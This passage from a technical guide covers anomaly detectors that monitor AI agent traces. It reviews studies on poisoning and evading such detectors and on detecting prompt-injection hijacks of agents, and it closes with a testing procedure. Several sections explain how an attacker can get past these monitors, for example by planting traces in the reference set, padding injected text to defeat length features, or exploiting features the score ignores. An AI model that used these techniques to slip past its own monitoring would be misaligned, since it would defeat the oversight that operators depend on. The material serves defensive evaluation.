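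Keeping the detector secret gives little protection. Kloft and Laskov assume that attackers know the method and can approximate the fitted model by watching the same ordinary traffic. Approximating the model is harder with an agent, since a customer of the shop sees only their own conversations. But in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Polino and Zanero (2020) attacked several fraud detectors with different amounts of inside knowledge, and knowing more hardly raised the success rate unless the attacker knew everything.

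### What each score leaves unguarded

A Mahalanobis detector passes every trace whose squared distance $D^2$ is below a cutoff $c$. A trace that is exactly average in all other directions can therefore lie up to $\sqrt{c}$ standard deviations out in one direction without being flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that limit is 3.7 standard deviations with two features, 6.7 with 20 and 21.8 with 384. An extra alarm for unusually small distances would not help, because with 384 features, a trace 20 standard deviations out in one direction and average in the rest has a $D^2$ of 400, close to the normal average of 384. Scoring small groups of features separately reduces how far a trace can deviate without being flagged.

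Taking logarithms makes that room larger in practice. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the logarithm of cost had a standard deviation of about 2.4, so a session 3.7 standard deviations above the median costs more than 7,000 times as much as the median session. A fixed spending limit handles this case better than any novelty score.

Neighbour and density scores rate traces in dense regions as normal, so an adversary can hide a bad trace among the agent's most common tasks. An adversary can also defeat a neighbour score by planting a few traces in the reference set. If the score uses the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, a bad trace scores as normal once the set contains ten near-copies of it, however large the set is. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the smallest number of planted points that would defeat the local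 outlier factor and two other methods. An operator can make planting harder by counting at most one neighbour per customer.

A feature can't affect an isolation forest's score if no tree splits on it. Suppose 0.1% of reference traces include a refund to an account the customer has never used. About 77% of random samples of 256 traces contain no such refund, so the trees built from those samples can't split on that feature. The remaining trees seldom split on it if there are many other features.

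Yang and colleagues' theorem implies that an adversary can hide changes in any feature that a learned embedding's training task did not require it to capture. A learned embedding is also vulnerable in a way that scores based on simple counts are not, because a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the network's output.

### Image detectors under attack

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, measured this weakness in image detectors. They treated CIFAR-10 photographs as normal and images from eight other collections as foreign. To push the detector's score in the wrong direction, they changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3%), which doesn't alter what a person sees. The table gives AUROC.

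| Detector | No changes | Normal images changed | Foreign images changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| ALOE, an earlier defence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD, their own defence | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The column for changed foreign images most closely resembles an attack on an agent, because an attacker rarely controls other customers' traces. In that column, a Mahalanobis detector's performance fell from nearly perfect to chance.

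A defence's measured robustness depends on the strength and target of the attack used to test it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) found that Mahalanobis distance and other standard detectors "fail drastically" under very small changes to images, and that training on altered images (ALOE) helped significantly. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, however, that evaluation changed pixels by only 1/255. Another defence had an AUROC of 0.813 when the changes were meant to fool the image classifier, but only 0.544 when they were meant to fool the detector.

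ATD trains a network to separate normal images from real and generated outliers, altering the normal images and the real outliers during training. It still did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.553, when CIFAR-100 was the normal data and both the normal images and the outliers were altered.

These figures are probably close to a worst case for traces, because the attacker in the main test could set every pixel and had full access to the detector. An outsider who writes to an agent controls only some text, and the agent then decides which tools to call. Changes that Azizmalayeri and colleagues designed against other detectors did much less damage to ATD, whose AUROC never fell below 0.865. They didn't report the same test for the undefended detectors.

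### Poisoning a network monitor

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied the poisoning of an anomaly detector on Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The detector found the four directions in which traffic varied most and scored each measurement by the size of the part outside those directions, much as *SubspaceAD* does for images. The operator refitted it every week. To flood one route unnoticed, the attacker first added extra traffic to that route during the training week. This made the route's volume vary more, so the detector's main directions turned towards it and the later flood received a lower score.

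*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that the detector missed 4% of floods on clean data. Adding 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. That attacker could see the traffic on only one link. In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), an attacker who knew all present and future traffic raised the miss rate to 38% with the same 10% increase. Nobody would have that knowledge in practice, so 38% is best treated as an upper limit for that amount of added traffic. With 30% more traffic, the same attacker evaded detection about 90% of the time, but the operator would probably notice so large an increase. Keeping more than four directions didn't protect the detector.

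Attackers needed less extra traffic when they poisoned the data gradually. When the extra traffic grew by only 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. The 2009 paper tested this slow poisoning on simulated traffic because the real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. The detector cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning, so an operator who tolerates more drift also tolerates more poisoning.

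### How far a limited share of the data can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov derived limits for a simpler detector, which flags any point more than a fixed radius from the average of its last $n$ accepted points. An attacker who supplies all the data can move the centre by one radius for every $n$ points. If the detector never discards old data, moving the centre by $D$ radii takes $n(e^D-1)$ points, so three radii take about $19n$ points instead of $3n$. But such a detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate change.

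An attacker normally supplies only a share $\nu$ of the data, and the rest pulls the centre back. A planted point can lie at most one radius ahead of the centre, so it moves the centre forward by $1/n$. Ordinary points still average at the original centre, so each moves it back by $D/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, which gives

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The expected shift stays below this value however long the attack lasts. The limit on the centre's shift is 0.05 radii for a share of 5% and 0.25 radii for a share of 20%.

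They tested the limit using web requests sent to a research institute, with 20 known exploits as the attacks to hide. The exploits lay close to the boundary, and the formula predicted that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic to hide one, depending on the exploit. For the exploit with the highest predicted share, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. At the example company, 15% would be about 750 sessions a day.

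This limit doesn't carry over to a Mahalanobis detector whose covariance matrix the operator also refits. Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed, partly because updating it would let an attacker poison the radius too. Planted traces stretch the ellipsoid as well as moving it. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference set and lie $a$ standard deviations out, their own squared distance is $(1-\varepsilon)a^2/(1+\varepsilon a^2)$, as in the earlier example of looping traces. They stay below the cutoff $c$ as long as

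$$a^2\le\frac{c}{1-(1+c)\,\varepsilon}.$$

At a share of $1/(1+c)$, the limit disappears. The table shows how far a trace can be from the original average and still pass after many refits, for two features and a cutoff of 13.8.

| Share of planted traces | Refitting the average only | Refitting the average and covariance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 standard deviations | 3.7 standard deviations |
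| 1% | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 4.1 | no limit |

With 384 features and a cutoff of 475, the limit disappears at a share of 0.21%, or about 11 of the company's 5,000 daily sessions. This worst case assumes that the planted traces are average in every other direction and that nobody reviews them. It is still another reason to keep the number of features small if the operator refits the detector automatically.

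### Evidence from banks

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors and named confidentiality as an obstacle to sharing results. Fraud detection should otherwise offer the best evidence, since fraudsters have a financial reason to look like ordinary customers.

In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues tested Banksealer, which learns each customer's spending habits and ranks transactions by how far they depart from those habits. Using data from a large Italian bank, they simulated a fraudster who knew how the system worked and disguised thefts as normal spending. The disguise hid a considerable number of thefts, but Banksealer caught up to 80% with a false-positive rate below 10%. That false-positive rate is too high for most agent operators. At the example company,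 a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would give about 500 false alarms a day and a precision of 1.6%. The detectors in the 2020 study did worse, missing between 60% and 100% of the attacks.

Separate models for each customer also detected more fraud than one model for the whole bank, but took more computation. A fraudster can more easily imitate an average customer than a particular one. The shop could likewise compare a trace with the same customer's earlier traces, if there are enough of them.

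*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much less effective attacks become when attackers can change only some of the fields in a record. The attacks targeted neural networks trained on labelled payments and loans, so the results concern classifiers, not novelty scores. The table counts the altered records that changed the network's decision and were still valid, averaged over three runs.

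| Dataset | Validity checked only after the attack | Validity enforced during the attack | Validity enforced, and only fields an attacker could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 94 | 4 |
| Lending Club loans | 4 | 2,071 | 2,832 |
| Sparkov simulated payments | 0 | 17 | 13 |

Limiting the attacker to writable fields nearly stopped the attack on IEEE-CIS but didn't help on the loan data. Zeng and colleagues explain that the loan model relied on fields that borrowers fill in themselves, such as income and loan amount, while the IEEE-CIS payment model relied more on fields that only the institution controls. An operator who generated attacks on the loan model carelessly and discarded the invalid ones would have found only four successes (first column) and wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

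### Defences and what they cost

Freezing the reference set stops all later poisoning, but the set goes out of date, and somebody has to check it for planted traces before it is frozen. If 6.8% of the traces are planted, a reviewer who reads 43 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 0.21% are planted, the reviewer has to read about 1,400 traces for the same chance, which takes nearly 240 hours at ten minutes each. The reviewer may also fail to recognise a planted trace, because it can be harmless on its own.

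If the operator has to keep refitting the detector, capping the number of traces each customer can contribute makes $\nu$ roughly the share of accounts that the attacker controls. The cap also underrepresents large legitimate customers, such as hotels. Kloft and Laskov suggest suspending updates when the false-alarm rate passes a limit, and a limit of 0.5% worked on their web traffic. For an agent, a model release could also push the rate past the limit, just when the detector needs a refit, so a person has to decide whether a release or an attack caused the rise.

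Robust fitting, such as the minimum covariance determinant described earlier, limits the influence of planted traces that lie far from the rest, though it can also discard traces of rare legitimate tasks. The defence in *ANTIDOTE* selects directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance, and sets its threshold from a heavy-tailed distribution. Rubinstein and colleagues report that this defence resisted poisoning far better than the original detector and performed almost as well on clean data.

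The most useful features to add for an agent are protected ones, which an outsider can't write. The shop's records show whether a refund account belongs to the customer and how old the customer's account is. The customer controls the wording of a request, and whoever wrote the document may control the length of a tool's output. As the loan data show, protected features help only if the score relies on them. An operator can check this by fitting the score to the protected features alone and measuring its recall on known bad traces.

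Training on altered examples was the best defence for the neural networks in *FraudBench*. On the loan data, it raised the area under the precision–recall curve during an attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about the level without an attack. This training requires labelled fraud or convincing substitutes. Clipping every value to within three standard deviations of the feature's mean gave no reliable benefit, probably because the attacks moved each feature by at most 0.1 on the standardised scale.

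Certified detectors come with a proof that small changes can't hide an anomaly. The simplest kind uses a score that never changes by more than its input does:

$$|s(x)-s(x')|\le\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Neighbour distance can't change by more than the features do, so a trace that scores $m$ above the threshold stays flagged after any change to its features smaller than $m$. The same holds for the Mahalanobis distance $D$ when changes are measured in standard deviations along uncorrelated directions. The neural network that produces the features is the weak point, because a small change to its input can change the features a lot. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) cites work on networks whose output changes no more than their input, and on certifying detectors by smoothing, which averages the output over noisy copies of the input.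 The guarantee covers only small changes, and an attacker who can rewrite a whole email can make larger ones.

A second check should therefore fail in different circumstances from the score. A refund tool that rejects payments after 30 days or to unknown accounts uses no reference set that an attacker could poison, but it stops only the abuses its designers foresaw. Random review can also catch abuses they didn't foresee. If attackers hijack 10 of 5,000 sessions a day and reviewers read 20 randomly chosen traces a day, the reviewers have a 70% chance of reading at least one hijacked trace within 30 days, however normal its score. The reading takes more than three hours a day, and reviewers still have to recognise the attack.

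## Testing a detector before relying on it

After choosing features and a reference set, an operator still has to choose a score. Published comparisons help only a little with that choice, but they are more useful for planning tests because they show several ways a good result can fail to carry over to real traffic.

### Comparisons on tabular data

Most comparisons of detectors use tabular data, where each case is a row of numbers, like a trace reduced to behavioural summaries. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested 14 label-free detectors on 57 datasets and found none statistically better than the rest. The results were clearer when they generated the anomalies themselves.

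| Type of anomaly | Example in agent traces | Best detector without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local: slightly outside a nearby cluster | A delivery question that takes 9 calls instead of 3 | Local outlier factor (LOF) |
| Global: far from everything | A run with extreme values on many features | Neighbour distance |
| Dependency: normal values that don't fit together | Six refunds after a single lookup | Neighbour distance, then LOF |
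| Clustered: many similar anomalies | Two hundred sessions hijacked in the same way | One-class support vector machine |

LOF did badly on clustered anomalies, so an operator who picks the score that works best for one type of misbehaviour may do poorly on another. The 14 detectors did not include Mahalanobis distance, which should suit dependency anomalies because it measures departures from the usual correlations.

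Han and colleagues fitted the detectors to data that contained anomalies, whereas a novelty score's reference set should contain few. When they repeated each anomaly up to six times, the median detector's AUROC fell by about 16%, so anomalies in the reference set can make a detector worse. They also found that, with labels for only 1% of the anomalies, most partly supervised methods beat the best method that used no labels. An operator whose reviewers have confirmed some bad traces should therefore try training a second detector on them, although it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that reviewers haven't seen.

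Later comparisons produced different rankings. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023) tested 32 algorithms on 52 datasets. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour did best overall, and the extended isolation forest did best on the datasets with mostly global anomalies. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), which used 47 of the ADBench datasets, average AUROC was 0.762 for the original isolation forest, 0.729 for neighbour distance and 0.658 for LOF. Szalai and Horváth also found that the original 2008 forest scored slightly higher than their new method on smaller datasets, by 0.756 to 0.753.

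Data preparation may explain part of the disagreement. Bouman and colleagues removed duplicate rows, scaled features by their median and interquartile range, and averaged each algorithm's results over several settings. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* scaled features by their mean and standard deviation.

In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven simple scores on 690 datasets while varying the selection of datasets, the settings, the random seeds and the performance measure. Five of the seven each came first in more than 10% of the set-ups. For any competitive score, trying at most eight random set-ups was enough to find one that ranked it first. The selection of datasets and the settings had the largest effects. They recommend using at least 200 datasets, which few papers that introduce a new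 detector do.

The datasets may also favour certain scores. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, argue that most anomalies in ADBench resemble random noise and stand out on many features at once, which suits scores based on neighbour distance. As evidence, they analysed a successful 2024 detector built on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. They found that one version ranks cases in exactly the same order as the average squared distance to the nearest neighbours. Their own collection has 2,446 datasets, of which 790 contain real faults, frauds and similar events. A hijacked trace may be unusual on only one or two features, so ADBench results are probably a poor guide to how well a score would find it.

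A lead of a few hundredths in a published table is therefore a weak reason to choose a score. Comparing several scores on local traces is more informative and takes little computing time with a few dozen features.

### A model that switches to a faulty method

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly scores on a language model's internal activations. They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained "Alice" or one of 15 similar names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained "Bob" or one of 15 others. The detector had to recognise the second case from the activations.

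The reference set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test used hard questions with names not in the reference set, so even normal test cases were somewhat unfamiliar, as new tasks would be for an agent. The average AUROC on Mistral was 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 for LOF, and on Llama it was 0.741 and 0.762. These averages include tasks where detection was nearly perfect and others where it was close to chance. The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over the detectors tested.

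| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | No |

Three of Llama's five poor results are weak evidence against the detectors, because the model hadn't learned to switch and there was little to detect. Another flaw in the population task, shared with the science questions, was that nearly all the easy questions had one answer and nearly all the hard ones had the other, so every test case looked different from the reference set. The sentiment task is the clearest failure, because the behaviour both detectors were meant to catch was present and the average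 AUROC was still close to 0.5 on both models.

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by responding to the absence of "Alice". With more names, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Mistral fell or stayed the same on every task but one. Johnston and colleagues would have overestimated their detectors if they had kept the earlier version.

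Changing the score made little difference. Across tasks and layers of the network, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF had a correlation of 0.97. Both scores therefore tended to do well or badly on the same tasks, though they may not have flagged the same examples. The correlation was only 0.60 when LOF used different features, which estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer. An operator whose detector performs badly should therefore try new features before new scores, although combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the results here.

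EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, called the results discouraging and deprioritised the work for now. It concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

### Mistakes in teams of agents

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on the actions of agents that solve escape-room puzzles together. One agent picks the real clue from among fakes, another solves the maths or coding problem in it, and a third uses the answer to adjust an instrument such as a clock. The program that generates the puzzles has every correct answer, so it can label each action automatically. The data contained 17,180 labelled actions, of which 19.68% were wrong. Ma and colleagues trained the detectors on four fifths of the actions and tested them on the rest.

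| Training data | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong actions, no labels | Isolation forest | 0.543 |
| | Neighbour distance | 0.488 |
| | LOF | 0.378 |
| Right actions only | Autoencoder | 0.511 |
| | One-class support vector machine | 0.600 |
| | Autoencoder on a graph of the agents | 0.702 |
| Right actions and a few labelled wrong ones | DeepSAD, an extension of Deep SVDD | 0.803 |
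| All actions with labels | XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 0.878 |

The first three rows are a poor guide to how these scores would do with a clean reference set, because almost a fifth of the training data was wrong. Masking may explain why LOF did worse than chance. The six detectors trained only on right actions are a better guide, and they ranged from 0.415 to 0.702.

The XGBoost result is probably too high. Ma and colleagues split the actions at random, so actions from one run could be in both the training and the test data. Each action's embedding also covers the text of all earlier actions in that run, so the two sets shared text. An operator should keep all of a run's actions on one side of the split.

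Planning mistakes were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51. In the hardest puzzles, for example, an agent can choose a puzzle that seems sensible but later locks an instrument the team needs. When one mistake led to others, the detectors caught an average of 29% of the first mistakes and 47% of those in the middle of the chain. A reviewer who opens a flagged action should also read the steps before it, which may contain the cause.

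These were honest mistakes by agents, and an attack might leave clearer signs.

### A high AUROC and mostly false alarms

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) is the most thorough test of such detectors. It first examines eleven earlier evaluations, including those of *Trajectory Guard*, *TrajAD* and *Skynet*. In tests that mixed normal and bad cases, the share of bad cases ranged from 16% to 86%. No evaluation varied its share, and six did not test on a second benchmark or source.

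They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic traces in which attackers try to redirect an agent through text it reads. Most of their detectors learned from labelled attacks, so the results are more informative about features, thresholds and test methods than about novelty scores. They set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and calculated precision for traffic in which 2% of sessions are hijacked.

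| What the detector reads | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural summaries | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| Summaries and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Summaries and the order of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| All the words in the trace | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Each day at the example company, it would catch about 8 of the 10 hijacked sessions and raise nearly 960 false alarms.

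The kind of normal trace in the test mattered as much. AgentDrift includes hard negatives, which are harmless traces made to resemble attacks. The same detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all normal traffic were ordinary and 0.039 if it were all hard negatives. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which normal traces the test contained.

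A detector that flags no harmless traces in a test may still flag some in use. The word-based detector flagged none of 825 harmless traces, but with so few traces, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%. At the example company, that rate would reduce its precision to roughly 25%.

### Tools the detector has never seen

Agents gain new tools over time, and a detector that relies on tool names may not know what to do with them. Abbasi and colleagues measured this with tool coverage:

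$$\kappa=\frac{\text{test calls to tools that appeared in the normal training traces}}{\text{all tool calls in the test traces}}.$$

They lowered the coverage by hiding a random selection of tool names during the test, with everything else unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
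| Summaries only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Summaries and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Summaries and the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The ranking of the three detectors reversed completely. The better detectors had already lost their advantage somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so that advantage can disappear even if an agent keeps some of its tools.

The cause was input that was missing or rare in the training data. The third detector represents every unknown tool with the same list of numbers, but no training trace contained an unknown tool, so training never adjusted that list. In the second detector, all the tool counts became zero. Few training traces looked like that, and the detector's weights happened to push such traces towards being classified as attacks.

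Abbasi and colleagues improved the third detector with a simple fix, replacing each tool with the "unknown" marker 20% of the time during training. The new version had an AUROC of 0.943 with all tools known and 0.794 with none known, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

A novelty score built on tool counts has a similar weakness. If the shop splits its refund tool into two new ones, every refund trace appears to contain no refund. Grouping tools by function avoids this, because both new tools then count as refunds. Summaries that don't name tools also avoid the problem.

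Embeddings don't have this problem, because a new tool's name is just more text, but their thresholds can still fail. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that uses step embeddings on five subject areas missing from its training data, such as banking and medicine. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in all five. But with its original threshold, recall fell from about 80% to 35% in banking and 62% in email. In the other three areas, the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%.

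New tasks caused far fewer problems than new tools. AUROC hardly changed on 35 tasks absent from training, probably because all the tasks in one area of AgentDrift use the same tools. Zavrak's non-text features, however, did much worse on new tasks. The reversal also appeared less consistently when Abbasi and colleagues held out whole groups of tasks on a second benchmark, so its size will vary between agents.

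### Results on a second benchmark

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, provides recorded runs of commercial models on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 normal ones. Only 7.5% of the tool calls were to tools that also appeared in AgentDrift.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
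|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Summaries and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Summaries and the order of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| All words | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. The right-hand column shows that most features could separate the AgentDojo runs when the detectors were trained on similar runs, so they failed mainly because the benchmark changed. The two benchmarks differ in tools, attacks, tasks and labels, and the test can't show which difference caused the failure.

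A detector can be nearly perfect on one benchmark and useless on another because it can rely on wording specific to one benchmark. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless traces but only 5% of attacked ones, because the two kinds of trace come from different templates. In AgentDojo, a rule that looks for five fixed phrases used in the attacks has an AUROC of 0.998. A detector can learn these differences in wording without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

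One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did carry over. It is a prompt that has a language model judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It needs no training on traces and doesn't read the tools' outputs. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be slightly optimistic, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

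AlignmentCheck still raised too many false alarms. With Llama, it flagged 90% of the hijacked runs but also 17.3% of the normal ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 if 2% of runs are hijacked. With Claude, precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo but only 0.054 on AgentDrift, where it flagged 31% of the harmless traces.

These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example, where a novelty score sent 8 hijacked and 250 normal traces a day to a language-model judge. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the score's errors, the judge would keep about 7 of the hijacked traces in each case.

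| Judge, with its measured rates | False alarms a day reaching a person | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, rates from AgentDojo | 43 | 14% |
| Claude, rates from AgentDojo | 9 | 43% |
| Claude, rates from AgentDrift | 78 | 8% |

The real figures could be worse, because the judge is likely to misclassify normal traces that a novelty score flags more often than typical ones. Even so, all three combinations have higher precision than the novelty score alone, which has a precision of 3%.

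### A feature that an attacker can change

Most of the signal in the ten behavioural summaries came from the length of tool outputs. Attacked traces in AgentDrift had shorter outputs, even at steps the attack hadn't affected, so the cue probably came from the program that wrote the traces. Two features measuring output length did almost as well as all ten summaries on unfamiliar subject areas.

When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text, as an attacker could, recall fell sharply.

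| Detector | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and tool counts | 77% | 3% |
| Summaries and the order of tools | 68% | 0% |
| Step embeddings | 80% | 53% |

They changed only the recorded traces and didn't check whether the longer text would still have fooled the agent. But adding harmless text to a document is easy, so an operator should assume an attacker will try it. In AgentDojo, the cue was slightly reversed, with longer outputs in the hijacked runs.

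### A test procedure

The steps below start with checks that need only normal traces and end with those that need the most new data. They apply when the operator fits the novelty score to normal traces and uses bad traces only for testing.

1. Check the records, then hold out normal traces. In an early version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues matched tool calls to outputs by an identifier that some models leave empty or reuse, which gave some steps the wrong output. Correcting this changed about 15% of the AgentDojo traces. Once the records are right, hold out one set of normal traces to choose the threshold and another to measure the false-positive rate, with each customer's traces in only one set. If 3,000 traces in the second set produce no alarms, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

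2. Collect bad traces and state the prevalence. The operator can attack a copy of the agent that has no access to real accounts, using several different methods. Fifty bad traces give only a rough figure, since catching 40 of them is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from 67% to 89%. Calculate precision from the measured rates at several plausible prevalences, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 1%. Discarding bad traces until the test set has the right share wastes data. When Abbasi and colleagues tried it, their margin of error was about 2.5 times as wide. Decide in advance whether an attack that the agent ignored counts as bad, because this choice can change the result.

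3. Add hard negatives. For the shop, these could include a hotel that returns twenty kettles, an employee who checks forty orders for a stocktake, and an email that quotes a phishing message in order to report it. Report their false-positive rate separately from that of ordinary traces, and estimate how common they are in real traffic before combining the two.

4. Compare the detector with a simple content baseline. Train an ordinary classifier on word counts, using half of the normal and bad test traces, and test it on the other half. If it separates them almost perfectly, look at the words it relies on. A date, a template or a repeated attack phrase means that the test is too easy, and the bad traces need rewriting. Then change whatever an outsider can write, such as the length of a document, and score the same traces again.

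5. Test new tools. Measure the tool coverage of recent traffic first. Then remove all traces that use a certain tool from the reference set, refit the score, and see how it treats normal traces that use that tool. Repeat this with several tools, including some that the agent uses often. If false alarms rise sharply, group the tools by function or rely more on features that don't name them.

6. Test a later period. Fit the score to traces from January to March, for example, and test it on traces from April without changing the threshold. The later period should include a model update or a change of prompt if possible. A random split can't replace this step, because it puts traces from before and after each change on both sides.

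7. Test a second source, such as another team's agent or a public benchmark. Take both the normal and the bad traces from that source, or the detector may succeed merely by recognising where a trace came from. Then refit the score to the second source's normal traces and repeat the test. If only the refitted version works, each agent needs its own reference set and threshold. If neither version works, the features probably don't capture that kind of misbehaviour, and a different score is unlikely to help.
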